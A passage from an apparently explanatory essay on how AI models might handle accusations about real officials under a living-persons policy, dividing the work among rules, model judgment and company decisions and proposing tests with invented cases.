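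| Accusations | Find words such as "charged" in a draft | Whether a report describes an investigation, a charge or a conviction | Decide whether one newspaper is enough for a local official |
| Abstention | Block an accusation that has no accepted source | Whether the wording hints at something it shouldn't | Set the level of confidence required and hear complaints |

The company can make most of the decisions in the last column in advance, and a model can then apply them to thousands of officials. The tasks left to the model are the least tested. The studies of neutrality and citation types tested related skills, but nobody seems to have published a test of a model on the living-persons policy itself. A company could build one from cases like Roe's, using invented people and pages, and change one fact at a time to see whether the model's answer changes when it should.

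The docket is different, because no decision made in advance can establish whose case it is. Somebody has to call the court to find out. A reporter at the *Courier* can do that before publishing, but an assistant can't while a user is waiting for an answer.
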